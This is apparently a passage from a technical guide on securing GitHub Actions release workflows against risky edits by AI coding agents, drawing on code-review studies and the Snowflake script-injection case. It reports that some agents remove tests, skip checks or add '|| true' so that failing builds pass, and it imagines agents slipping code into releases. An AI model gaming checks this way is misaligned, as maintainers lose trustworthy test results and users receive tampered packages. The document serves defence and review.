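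The benefit of an instruction is probably smaller in everyday work than in the experiment. Volunteers who hear that a study is about security can guess that the code contains a security flaw. A code owner knows from experience that most changes to `release.yml` are harmless, and reminders will have less effect as they are repeated.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Telling reviewers to look for flaws also works better when they already know what the flaws look like. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave each of 146 people one of two versions of a Java change that managed employees' holidays. They didn't at first tell anyone that the study was about security.

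In one version, the program pasted text from a user into a database command. This flaw, SQL injection, works much like script injection and appears in many textbooks. Of the 80 people who reviewed this version, 52 found the flaw. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which let users give themselves an unfair benefit. Only 14 of the 66 people who reviewed it found that flaw, although both versions failed to check user input.

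The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had overlooked the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Only 7 of the 52 who had overlooked the missing check on the number found it. Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants had not found the flaw in their version.

Eight people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. A code owner who finds one problem in a workflow should therefore read the rest of the file before sending the change back.

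Reviewers who have seen an example of script injection will recognise the problem with an issue title inside a `run` line as quickly as most developers recognise SQL injection, but to other reviewers the Snowflake line looks like careful text processing. A release team can change this with little effort, since one worked example may be enough to make the pattern familiar.

### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium OS

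Experiments use artificial tasks, but *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined real reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. It compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one.

The flaws reviewers caught were very different in kind from those they missed. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which are visible in a line or two. Of the flaws caused by poor checking of input, they caught 9 and missed 72. Of those in access control, which determines who may do what, they caught 8 and missed 58. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to miss flaws that only become clear when the code runs or when someone understands a larger part of the program. The Snowflake flaw fits this description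 because it depended on the order in which two programs processed the line.

The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments and took the missed ones from the project's bug tracker, so these numbers are not detection rates. For example, the 9 and 72 don't mean that a reviewer has a one-in-nine chance of catching bad input checks. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has discovered. The differences between categories are more informative, although they could partly reflect which kinds of flaw people later report.

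Paul and colleagues also looked for factors that correlated with whether reviewers caught a flaw. The strongest was the number of directories a change touched, with flaws more likely to be missed in changes that touched more of them. Reviewers who had done a large share of the earlier reviews of the same file did better. Those who had done the most reviews overall did worse, possibly because they were tired or rushed. Flaws in changes labelled as bug fixes had over four times the odds of detection, which may be another sign that people find more when they have a reason to be suspicious. These are all correlations, so changing one of these factors might not change how many flaws reviewers catch.

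In the study, "ownership" means the share of a file's lines that a developer had written, and it made no significant difference. This is not the same as being a code owner, but the finding suggests choosing owners who regularly review the workflow files over those who wrote most of them.

A second approval from the release team may find fewer extra flaws than a maintainer would hope, but it is still useful for making sure that at least one approver did not ask for the change.

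The finding about directories supports a rule that an agent fixing a bug should put any edit to `release.yml` in a separate pull request. The owner can then read a short change with a title that describes it, instead of looking for three lines of workflow among hundreds of lines of source code.

### What carries over to workflow files

None of these studies looked at workflow files separately or tested how people review code from today's agents, so their percentages can't predict how often a release team will miss a dangerous edit. Code owners know their project and have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, which should make them more careful than volunteers reviewing a stranger's Java. But they may also have other requests waiting. An agent's pull request often comes with a clear description, which could help an owner understand the change or lead them to read less of it.

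The reasons reviewers missed flaws are more likely to apply to workflow files than the rates at which they missed them. Reviewers were thinking about something else, lacked a particular piece of knowledge or could not see enough of the context. The last two problems are worse with workflow files.

The meaning of an expression depends on where it is. `${{ github.event.issue.title }}` is safe in the `env` section of the old Snowflake workflow and dangerous in the `run` section of the new one, because different programs process the two sections. Position also matters in the date library's `release.yml`, where only the last step can read the publishing token. If an agent moved the `env` line further up and changed its indentation, the whole job could read the token, including the scripts that `npm ci` runs. On the review page, the owner would see one line removed and an almost identical line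 added.

Much of the information an owner needs is outside the changed lines. GitHub shows a few lines around each edit, but the trigger is usually at the top of the file. The Snowflake line was so dangerous because any user's issue could start the workflow. If only maintainers could have started it, using text they had written themselves, the same line would have been a much smaller risk. Other information isn't in the repository. The workflow contained the name of a Jira credential, but nothing in the file showed that the credential could read security reports.

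Some of the developers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey said they struggled to check third-party libraries, because the code wasn't always in the project they were reviewing. They also found it hard to see how separate parts of a program affected each other's security. Reviewers face both problems when a workflow passes a secret to a third-party action, which takes only two or three lines.

Passing tests provide little information about many workflow changes. When an issue triggers a workflow, GitHub runs the version on the main branch, so the tests on Snowflake's pull request could not have run the new `jira_issue.yml` in response to a real issue before the merge. Even after a merge, a vulnerable workflow normally does its job. In this case, tickets would have appeared in Jira as before if nobody used an apostrophe.

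Removing a protection can also look like tidying up. Unblocked argues that the old Snowflake code was probably a deliberate defence, but that nothing in the change explained its purpose. The company sells a product that shows reviewers a project's past decisions, so it has an interest in this explanation. The explanation is still plausible, because someone who didn't know why the variable was there would see only an extra step between the title and the command.

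### A review procedure

The experiments give the best support to the simplest measure, which is to ask explicitly for a security review. GitHub's request tells owners that a file needs their approval but doesn't tell them what to look for. A project can have an automatic comment posted on every pull request that changes a release file:

> This change affects our release process. Please look for ways it could run someone else's commands, expose a credential or alter what we publish.

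The comment should appear only on these pull requests, or people will soon stop reading it.

The five questions below are meant to help the owner find the relevant facts. They come from the Snowflake case and from the attacks that didn't need a merge. Since checklists made no measurable difference in the experiment, owners shouldn't treat the questions as boxes to tick. The owner answers each one with a fact from the complete file and writes the answer in the review, where other people can correct it if it's wrong. This should reduce the two problems that participants reported with checklists, ignoring the list and lacking the knowledge to use it, but that is a reasoned guess and the method is untested.

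1. What can trigger this workflow? The `on` section lists the events. For each one, the owner writes down who can cause it. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, for example, while publishing a release requires write access. The owner also checks every `if` condition against those events, and asks whether the value it uses exists each time and what happens if it is empty.

2. Whose text enters it? The owner searches the file for `${{` and looks at every match inside a `run` section or any other script. Outsiders may control titles, descriptions, comments, branch names, commit messages and filenames. Text from any of these should go through an environment variable, as in the old Snowflake code. A search like this works even for an owner who has never seen a script injection. A variable offers no protection if the workflow gives the text to an AI agent.

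3. Which permissions and secrets does it hold? The owner reads the `permissions` section and searches for `secrets.`. If there is no `permissions` section, the repository's default applies, and the owner has to look in the settings. For each secret, the owner finds out which steps can use it and what it allows on the other service. The person who created the credential may be the only one who knows.

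4. Which outside code does it run? This includes every action after `uses`, every package the job installs and every script it downloads. It also includes code from the pull request itself, if the workflow fetches that. For a pinned action, the owner checks that the commit belongs to the action's own history.

5. What does the change remove? The owner reads the deleted lines on their own before looking at what replaces them, and works out what each one prevented. A line that has moved counts as a removal.

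For the last question, git can find the commit that first added a line. This command lists every commit that added or removed the variable's name in the Snowflake workflow:

```
git log -S'ISSUE_TITLE' -- .github/workflows/jira_issue.yml
```

The oldest result usually leads to the original pull request, where someone may have explained the reason. If the owner can't find an explanation, the author of the new change should explain why the removal is safe. An agent can produce a convincing explanation for almost any edit, so the owner has to check the agent's explanation against the code.

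Once an owner has worked out why a line is there, a comment can save the next person the trouble:

```yaml
# Outsiders write this title. Keep it out of the run section.
ISSUE_TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
```

Anyone who later deletes the line will have to delete the warning comment too, and a reviewer is more likely to notice that. An agent that edits the file will also read the comment.

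### The questions applied to the Snowflake workflow

An owner who had asked these questions about the June 2026 pull request could have written the following answers.

| Question | Answer | What the owner could have asked the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anyone who opens an issue can start it, and the condition checks a value that issues don't have | Whom should the condition exclude? |
| Text | A stranger's title goes straight into a command | Why is the title no longer in a variable? |
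| Permissions and secrets | A Jira credential that can read engineering, compliance and bug bounty projects | Can the workflow use a credential that only creates tickets? |
| Outside code | None in the lines that Wiz published | No question |
| Removal | The variable, and the way `jq` received the title | What did the variable protect against? |

The answer to the question about text would have been enough to stop the change. The answer about the removal would also have been enough if the owner had traced the old code's purpose. The answer about the trigger shows how serious the flaw was, since any stranger could have exploited it. The question about secrets might have helped even if the owner had missed the flaw. An attacker who stole a credential that could only create tickets would have been a nuisance but could not have read Snowflake's security reports.

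It is easy to design questions that catch a flaw someone has already explained, so the procedure needs a harder test. One is the earlier example of an agent's step that alters the date library just before `npm publish`. An owner could answer all five questions correctly and still approve that step, because it leaves the trigger unchanged, uses no text from outsiders, needs no new permission or secret, runs no outside code and removes nothing.

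For any workflow that publishes something, the owner therefore has to ask a sixth question: which steps can change the files that users receive? In the date library, the build script that `npm publish` starts should be the only one. The owner would find that the new step can change them too, and could ask why a release needs it.

Most changes won't take this long. If an agent only raises the version of Node.js that the tests use, the owner can confirm in a minute or two that none of the earlier answers has changed. The check is quicker if the release team keeps the answers in a comment at the top of each workflow file and updates them with every change. If an edit then adds a trigger or a secret without updating the comment, the owner has an obvious reason to look more closely.

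## Adding safeguards that do not depend on the reviewer noticing

An owner with six good questions to ask will still sometimes approve a dangerous change. A project can prepare for that by keeping agents from editing workflow and release files, running tools that detect flaws, and arranging its releases so that one bad merge does little damage. Limiting the damage deserves the most effort because it still works when the owner and the tools both miss the problem.

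### Credentials that cannot change workflows

GitHub requires a separate permission for changes to workflow files, so a token with write access to the rest of a repository may still be unable to edit `release.yml`. GitHub (2020) introduced the permission for GitHub Apps, which are integrations with their own identity and rights. The equivalent for personal access tokens is the `workflow` scope. The automatic `GITHUB_TOKEN` can't have this permission.

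Suppose the date library's bot account uses a token without permission to change workflow files. If an agent uses that token to push an edit to `release.yml` on any branch, GitHub rejects the push, so the edited workflow can't run on the agent's branch before anyone reviews it.

GitHub (2023) began requiring the same permission when a token uses the API to create a release from a commit that changes a workflow file, unless a branch or tag points to that commit. Because of this exception, the project still needs its rule about who can create version tags.

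Withholding the permission takes almost no effort to set up, but it protects only `.github/workflows`. The bot could still edit `package.json`, `tools/release/build.js` or a local action. The restriction also doesn't apply to an agent that uses Jonas's credentials, and GitHub, not the project, decides what Copilot's agent can do. A maintainer can test the restriction by asking an agent to change a comment in a workflow file. The test should use the agent's normal setup, because the computer it runs on may hold a second credential with more rights.

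### Push rules on paths

A push rule rejects any push that changes a listed path. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, it applies to every branch and fork of the repository. Push rules require a paid plan and work only in private and internal repositories, so they aren't available for the date library, which is public.

A company with a private repository could start from the example push rule in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025), which blocks changes to `.github/workflows/*` for everyone except administrators. Unlike the token permission, a push rule can cover the whole inventory of release files. Push rules can also exempt named paths (GitHub, *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions*, 2026), so a project could block all of `.github` except its issue templates.

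Push rules also help when an attacker uses a stolen account to add a malicious workflow on a new branch of a private repository. GitHub's hold on suspicious runs doesn't apply there, but a push rule would reject the file unless the stolen account was on the bypass list.

A push rule can't distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account, so an agent working as an administrator would be exempt. Developers would have to ask an administrator to push even a small workflow fix. A push rule therefore suits a repository where only a few people change the automation.

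### Restrictions on an agent's patch

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows tool, the agent records its changes instead of pushing them, and a separate job checks which files they touch before creating a pull request. By default, the job refuses changes to files on GitHub's protected list. With the setting `fallback-to-issue`, it instead opens an issue containing the proposed change, which a person can apply or reject.

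A stricter setting, `allowed-files`, refuses every file that the project hasn't listed:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files: ["src/**", "test/**", "docs/**"]
```

With this setting, the agent can't change `.npmrc`, `Dockerfile` or the date library's build script, all of which are missing from GitHub's default list. It also can't change a release file that the maintainer's trace overlooked. According to GitHub, the two checks are independent, so to let the agent edit `package.json`, the project would have to add it to the allowed files and also relax the protected-file setting.

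Pull requests from this tool don't start automated tests by default. This keeps unreviewed code off the runners, but someone has to arrange for the tests to run. These settings don't affect agents that people run in other ways.

### The maintenance that restrictions prevent

Workflow files need regular, dull maintenance, such as replacing an action that no longer works on current runners. Agents are good at this, and if they can't edit the files, some of it won't get done. An outdated workflow can be a security problem if it uses a version of an action that lacks a security fix.

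I expect the date library's `release.yml` to need only a few edits a year, so banning agents from editing it would cause little inconvenience. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic version updates, can propose new versions of actions. A ban would be much more inconvenient for a company with hundreds of repositories. It could give one maintenance agent a GitHub App with the workflow permission, restrict that agent to the workflow directory, and withhold the permission from all other agents. The release team would still review every change.

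A ban on editing `package.json` and the lockfile is harder to justify, because it would stop agents from adding a dependency or replacing a vulnerable one. Most projects should let agents propose these changes and should rely on review, backed by limits on what a release can do.

The `fallback-to-issue` setting is a useful compromise for rare edits. The person who applies the agent's patch becomes the author of the pull request, so GitHub requires someone else to approve it. This is stricter than what GitHub requires when an ordinary bot account opens the pull request.

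### Workflow analysers

A workflow analyser reads a workflow file without running it and reports patterns known to be dangerous. Of these tools, zizmor and poutine focus on security, while actionlint mainly looks for syntax that GitHub might reject or misread.

In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) compared nine analysers on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. To measure accuracy, they examined 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, of which 330 were actions or other dependencies without a fixed version.

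| Tool | Weaknesses compared | Real weaknesses found | Findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven kinds that both it and poutine cover | 59% | 23% |
| poutine | The same seven kinds | 11% | 57% |
| actionlint | The five kinds it covers | 25% | 44% |
| Semgrep | Script injection and similar flaws | 57% | 73% |
| scharf | Dependencies without a fixed version | 90% | 99% |
| zizmor | Dependencies without a fixed version | 14% | 100% |

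The sample contained 71 weaknesses of the seven kinds in the first two rows. The percentages imply that zizmor found about 42 of them and raised about 140 false alarms, between two and three per workflow. poutine found about eight and raised about six false alarms. actionlint found all 18 compatibility problems and, judging by its overall rate, nothing else.

I think zizmor is a better starting point for a small project than actionlint and poutine, which Fares and colleagues recommend. A maintainer with three workflows can check every zizmor warning in an afternoon, and poutine's short list would probably omit most of the real problems. zizmor is also fast and took about a tenth of a second per workflow. Starting with actionlint and poutine makes sense for a company that would otherwise face thousands of false alarms.

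These figures are for versions from June 2025, and current versions may do better or worse. The hand-checked sample had only 14 injection flaws, in five workflows.

zizmor's rule for injection is broad enough that it should flag the unsafe Snowflake line, which put an issue's title directly into a command. The condition in the same workflow is a harder test. Some analysers look for conditions that are always true, but the example that Fares and colleagues give comes from a formatting mistake, while Snowflake's was always true because issues lack the value it checked. A tool might recognise one and miss the other. The workflow rules in these tools also don't cover a release script such as `build.js`.

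GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, wasn't in the comparison because one of its components isn't open source. Its workflow checks were optional when GitHub's *Find and fix Actions workflows vulnerabilities with CodeQL (Public Preview)* (2024) announced them. CodeQL now runs by default on code from Copilot, Claude and Codex when people start those agents through GitHub. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* explains that the agent tries to fix any findings before it finalises the pull request. A clean result doesn't prove that a change is safe, since GitHub's security tools scanned the Snowflake change and reported no problems.

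A project can require a successful scan before merging. But if the scan is a workflow, an agent could weaken it in the same pull request the scan is meant to check, so the code owner should treat any such edit as the removal of a protection.

### Measured performance of AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can comment on flaws for which nobody has written a rule, but early results were poor. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) tested Copilot's reviewer on code with planted vulnerabilities. The reviewer commented on typos and style but almost never flagged the serious flaws.

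More recent tools do better, though they often give the wrong reason for rejecting a change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests that each contained a known vulnerability. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them, but it identified the vulnerability in only 16 and objected to something else in the other eight. A maintainer who fixed only that other problem before merging would still have introduced the vulnerability.

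CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities that a reviewer could confirm from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required reading other files.

Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, which searches the rest of the repository for evidence. Using a DeepSeek model, it identified 22 of the 31, although the comparison may favour it because PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of those flaws with a different model. In separate tests, it identified the flaw in all 37 pull requests that removed an existing protection and in three of seven where a fix had left out a needed protection. It wrongly blocked four of 50 harmless changes with the DeepSeek model and five with GPT-5.5.

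The result for those 37 cases is encouraging because a protection was also removed at Snowflake. But the study didn't focus on workflow files. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models outperformed conventional analysers, but it excluded configuration files and scripts. An owner therefore can't assume that these detection rates apply to `release.yml`.

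AI and human reviewers seem to miss similar flaws, since people in the Chromium OS study also tended to miss those that depended on a larger part of the program. Adding a second AI reviewer wouldn't supply facts from outside the repository, such as what a Jira credential can read. An owner can use an AI reviewer's comments as leads to check, but a lack of comments is weak evidence that a workflow is safe.

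AI review may be more useful for release scripts, which workflow analysers don't cover. In October 2026, GitHub announced AI Scan, which checks pull requests in languages its rule-based scanning doesn't support, including Shell (Help Net Security, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, 2026).

### Tokens with fewer permissions

If a harmful line gets through all these checks, the damage depends on what its job can access. The simplest safeguard is to limit the permissions of `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A workflow can begin with `permissions: {}`, which gives the token no access, and then grant each job only what it needs. If a job's token can only read files, a harmful line in that job can't use it to push a commit or delete a release.

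Older projects should also check their default settings. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, explains that GitHub made the token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval allowed by default. Maintainers should disallow such approvals so that a workflow can't supply one of the project's required approvals.

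Restricting the token's permissions may break a job that relied on a permission nobody had noticed. The log of each run lists the permissions its token had, which makes the problem easier to find. The restriction doesn't affect other credentials, so a job with a read-only token can still publish if it also has an npm token.

Many attackers have exploited the `pull_request_target` trigger. GitHub was due to start blocking it by default in public repositories, with some exceptions, on 2 December 2026.

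### Secrets behind a deployment approval

A project can put its publishing rights in a GitHub environment and name reviewers for it. GitHub then pauses each job that uses the environment and withholds the environment's secrets until one of those reviewers approves. An optional setting stops the person who started the run from approving the job.

This approval happens at release time, so it can catch a problem that was missed at the merge. It also covers a release made from an unreviewed commit, if the approver checks which commit the run uses. The date library releases from tags, so its environment has to accept tags such as `v2.4.1` and not only protected branches.

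Requiring a reviewer to approve each release means that someone has to be available every time. If that person approves without checking, the step only delays the release. In private repositories, this requirement may also need a more expensive plan.

In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for secrets tied to a particular workflow, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive them. It also planned a firewall to restrict the addresses a runner can contact, with a preview due in late 2026. The firewall could stop a script from sending a credential to an attacker's server, but it couldn't keep an altered package from reaching npm, because the release has to connect to npm.

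### Pinned actions and their own dependencies

Even large companies often leave actions unpinned. In the sample that Fares and colleagues checked by hand, 45 of 54 had at least one dependency without a fixed version.

A pinned action can still change if it calls other actions by their labels. GitHub plans to fix this with a `dependencies:` section in the workflow file that records the exact commit of every action, including those that other actions call. If the code doesn't match the record, the run stops before any job starts. Griffiths, who works for GitHub, listed these lockfiles as in public preview in October 2026.

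Pinned actions don't receive security fixes until someone updates the identifier. GitHub recommends that maintainers or Dependabot make those updates, and advises being suspicious of an outsider's pull request that changes an identifier. Pinning also can't make a bad version safe, so the owner still has to decide whether to trust the code that a new identifier points to.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

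Trusted publishing would remove the date library's stored npm token. But if a maintainer registers only the repository and the filename `release.yml`, an agent with the workflow permission could edit that file on its own branch so that it publishes on every push. The repository and filename would still match, so npm would accept the release.

npm also lets the maintainer name an environment in the registration, which closes the gap. If the edited workflow leaves the environment out, npm refuses to publish. If the workflow includes it, GitHub waits for the release team's approval and rejects a run from a branch that the environment doesn't allow.

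After the change, the maintainer should delete the old token and turn on the npm setting that disallows publishing with tokens. Maria could still publish from a laptop by using a second factor, but a copied token would no longer be enough for a thief to publish. During an approved run, any code in the publishing job can still request a credential, which is a good reason to keep other code out of that job.

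### Signed build records

A signed build record, often called a provenance attestation, links a package to the process that built it. When a public repository uses trusted publishing for a public package, npm adds a record of the repository, commit and workflow file. The signature depends on an identity that GitHub issues to the workflow run, so someone who uploads a package from a laptop can't forge a matching record. Users can verify these records for their installed packages with `npm audit signatures`.

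The record proves which workflow built a release, but not that the workflow was harmless. If the owner approved the agent's step that appends code to the date library before publication, the record would still correctly identify the project's own `release.yml` and the approved commit, and the signature would be valid.

Houwing describes a release process that failed in much this way. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. A cache stores files that later runs reuse to save time. The project's release workflow restored the altered files and built two malicious releases from them. The attackers uploaded two more with an old token. A build record for the first two releases would have been accurate but would not have helped users, who could have become suspicious of the other two because they lacked one.

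Build records take very little effort once a project uses trusted publishing, but they protect only users who check them. They also help an investigation, because someone who found strange code in the date library could follow the record to the workflow file and see the step that added the code.

### The date library's workflow before and after

This is the original release workflow, with the stored token on its last line:

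```yaml
on: {release: {types: [published]}}
permissions: {contents: read}
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm publish
        env: {NODE_AUTH_TOKEN: "${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}"}
```

The new version builds the package in one job and publishes it in another. Each `FULL_COMMIT_ID` stands for the 40-character ID of a commit the maintainer has checked.

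```yaml
on: {release: {types: [published]}}
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions: {contents: read}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_ID
      - run: npm ci
      - run: node tools/release/build.js
      - run: npm pack
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_ID
        with: {name: package, path: "*.tgz"}
  publish:
    needs: build
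    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm-release
    permissions: {id-token: write}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_ID
        with: {name: package}
      - run: npm publish ./*.tgz
```

The build job runs the project's scripts and dependencies but doesn't have permission to publish. It uses `npm pack` to put the result into the archive that users will download. The publishing job downloads this archive and sends it to npm without ever fetching the repository. npm doesn't run the package's scripts when it publishes a finished archive. The runner needs a version of npm recent enough for trusted publishing.

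GitHub pauses between the two jobs because `npm-release` requires approval. During the pause, a member of the release team can download the archive and compare it with the previous release, for example with `npm diff`. For the leap-year fix, the comparison should show one changed line and a new version number. If it also shows code that is not in the source, the reviewer can see the harm without understanding the workflow.

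| Event | Original workflow | New workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the `v6` label to malicious code | The code runs in the job that publishes | The pinned version keeps running |
| A dependency runs malicious code during the build | It can copy the publishing token or alter the package | It can alter the package but finds no publishing credential |
| An agent edits `release.yml` on a branch to publish at once | It can use the stored token | The run can't publish without the approved environment |
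| A thief copies the repository's stored secrets | The thief can publish until someone revokes the token | There is no npm token to copy |
| An owner approves a step that adds code to the package | Users receive the code | Users receive the code unless someone notices it before publication |

The new file is about twice as long, so it takes longer to review and leaves more room for mistakes. The approval may also be impractical for a project that publishes several times a day. Such a project could keep the other changes, compare packages automatically, and require a person's approval only when an unexpected file appears.

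### Decisions that remain with the owner

The last row of the table is the hardest to improve. A build is supposed to change files, and no permission can allow only the changes maintainers want. Comparing packages makes an unwanted change easier to see, but less so if the build compresses the code into one unreadable line.

An owner also has to judge whether a workflow needs a new permission. zizmor can report that a job has `contents: write`, but not whether the maintainers want the job to upload an archive. Tools can also check a new dependency or action for known vulnerabilities and pin its version, but someone has to decide whether to trust the people behind it with access to the release.

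### What a small project should adopt first

GitHub calls enabling CodeQL for workflows the most critical step. It is free for public repositories and worth doing, but a scanner helps only if it recognises the flaw. I would start with measures that work even when nobody does, in this order:

1. Move npm publishing to a trusted publisher tied to an environment with required approval, and delete the stored token.
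2. Give agents a separate account whose token can't change workflows. For Copilot's agent, keep the approval step for workflow runs.
3. Reduce each job's permissions, split building from publishing, and pin the actions. Let Dependabot propose updates.
4. Turn on CodeQL and run zizmor whenever a pull request changes a workflow.

An AI reviewer can be added later, because someone still has to check its comments. A sole maintainer can follow the same order but will have to allow self-approval in the environment, so the approval pause only gives them a chance to inspect the package before users receive it.

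## Measuring the workload and testing the control

A project that depends on the release team's approval needs to know how many requests the team will get and how often its review works. Studies of public repositories give a rough estimate of the number of requests, but a project has to test its own settings and reviewers to find out how well the review works.

### How often agents change automation

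*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that five agents opened in public GitHub repositories. In 2,383 of them (7.1%), agents changed the configuration for continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), the automated testing and publishing that workflow files control. About 97% of the CI/CD files they changed were for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation service.

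The paper also reports that 3.25% of changed files were written in YAML, a text format used by workflows and many other tools. This figure is easy to confuse with the 7.1%. Only a third of those YAML files were CI/CD configuration, or about 1.1% of all changed files. The share of pull requests is the figure to use for planning, because a pull request needs the owner's approval whether it changes one workflow or ten.

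Even 7.1% is probably too low for a team that owns a full list of release files, since Ghaleb counted only YAML. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, used a wider definition that included container files, server configuration and some scripts. About 9% and 10% of the merged agent pull requests in their two collections changed at least one such file. Neither study counted `package.json` or lockfiles as automation, and these may change more often than everything else on the date library's list.

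### Merges and passing builds as evidence of safety

People merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI/CD configuration and 71.8% of those that didn't. This gap doesn't show that reviewers were stricter about workflows. Copilot's pull requests were merged more often when they changed CI/CD configuration (59% against 41%), and so were Devin's (63% against 53%). Codex had the highest merge rates of the five agents but seems to have changed CI/CD configuration less often, which by itself lowers the average merge rate for CI/CD pull requests.

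Automated runs succeeded about equally often in both groups, at 75.6% and 74.9%. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code, but acknowledges that merges and successful builds may not fully capture whether code is correct. They are even weaker evidence that code is secure. A merge shows only that someone with merge rights accepted the change, as happened with the unsafe Snowflake workflow.

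A passing build shows that the commands finished without reporting an error, but a command that copies a credential can do that too. A pull request can also pass every test without running the edited lines, because some workflows, such as the date library's `release.yml`, start only when someone publishes a release.

The pull request may also have changed the test. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents respond to a failing build by removing tests, skipping a style check or adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command count as successful even when it fails. The guide tells reviewers to look for lower coverage thresholds, missing or skipped tests, workflows that no longer run on pull requests, and steps that now run only under certain conditions. It says reviewers should block the merge until someone justifies any change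 that weakens the checks.

Success rates also depend heavily on which runs a researcher counts. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 93% for Copilot and 94% for Codex. Ghaleb started from the same collection of pull requests but found 69% to 75% for Copilot and 64% for Codex. Shah and colleagues kept only runs that an agent had triggered and that ended in success or failure, which left only 180 runs for Codex. Ghaleb also included cancelled runs. Neither set of figures is a good reason to relax the review of an agent's workflow changes.

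### Agent changes that merge without a recorded review

Soualhi and Suleiman looked most closely at pull requests that changed application code and infrastructure together, which made up about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests in both collections. Between 43% and 56% of the ones they analysed merged without a review or comment from any person other than the author. Half of those merged within about 30 minutes. Among comparable pull requests by people, 19% merged without such a review or comment.

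To test whether infrastructure files affected review, the researchers paired each pull request with one from the same agent that changed a similar number of application files but no infrastructure. In the larger collection, with 687 pairs, 43% of the pull requests with infrastructure changes merged without review, compared with 47% of those without. In the smaller collection, with 80 pairs, the shares were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that people review agents' infrastructure changes less than agents' other work.

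The difference between agents and people is better supported. Among contributors with no formal connection to the project, 64% of agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 83% of people's. The 63.7% reduction the paper reports for this difference is in the odds of a review, after adjusting for size and other factors.

These numbers cover only pull requests from June and July 2025 that later merged, so they leave out every change that a reviewer rejected. A merge without a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because the developer who started the agent may have read every line before merging without comment.

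If a rule had required another person's approval, GitHub would have a review on record, so these changes must have merged where no such rule applied or where someone bypassed it. Mandatory code-owner review would prevent unreviewed merges of changes to owned files, but it would add some delay. Reviewed agent pull requests of this kind took a median of 50 hours to merge in one collection and 16 hours in the other. Most of that time was presumably spent waiting, since reviewing one change rarely takes 16 hours.

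### Estimating the hours

A maintainer can estimate the monthly workload by multiplying the number of pull requests by the share that touch owned files, the number of approvals each needs and the time per review. If agents open 400 pull requests a month, 7.1% touch owned files and each of those needs one approval, the owners get about 28 reviews. At 15 minutes each, that takes 7 hours.

The 15 minutes is an assumption. GitHub's guide sets out a ten-minute review for an entire agent pull request, with about one minute for changes to automation. One minute is enough to check a new version of Node.js, but not to find out what an unfamiliar credential can read, which may mean asking a colleague. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions, again for 400 pull requests a month. The 25% in the last row is a guess at what might happen if the team also owned `package.json` and the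 lockfile in a project with frequent dependency updates.

| Share touching owned files | Approvals needed | Minutes per review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | One | 10 | 5 |
| 7.1% | One | 15 | 7 |
| 7.1% | Two | 15 | 14 |
| 10% | One | 15 | 10 |
| 25% | One | 15 | 25 |

The choice of which files need code-owner review can affect the workload more than the reviewers' speed does. A team that can't handle the workload in the last row could remove the lockfile from code-owner review and check it automatically instead.

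Averages from public data may also be far off for a particular project. In 47% of the projects where agents changed any YAML, they did so in only one pull request, while ten projects accounted for a third of all the changed YAML files. A maintainer can get a better estimate by counting recent changes to the project's own release files:

```
git log --first-parent --since="6 months ago" --oneline -- \
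  .github tools/release package.json package-lock.json \
  .npmrc rollup.config.js Dockerfile | wc -l
```

The result covers changes by people and agents, and the owners have to review both. It leaves out unmerged pull requests, although those take up reviewers' time too.

Not all of these hours are additional work for the project. Lulla and colleagues compared the year before projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file with the year after. Designated owners did 26% more review work per pull request, but the total rose by only about 2%, mostly because reviews moved from other people to the owners. A manager who names two code owners can therefore expect them to have less time for other work, even if the team as a whole has as much time as before.

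### How often owners take part in public projects

Few popular projects have a CODEOWNERS file, and fewer still have a rule just for workflows. In a sample of projects with a file, Lulla and colleagues measured how often a listed owner reviewed, approved or merged a pull request. The answer was 19% of all the pull requests they collected. This doesn't mean that owners neglected the other 81%, for three reasons:

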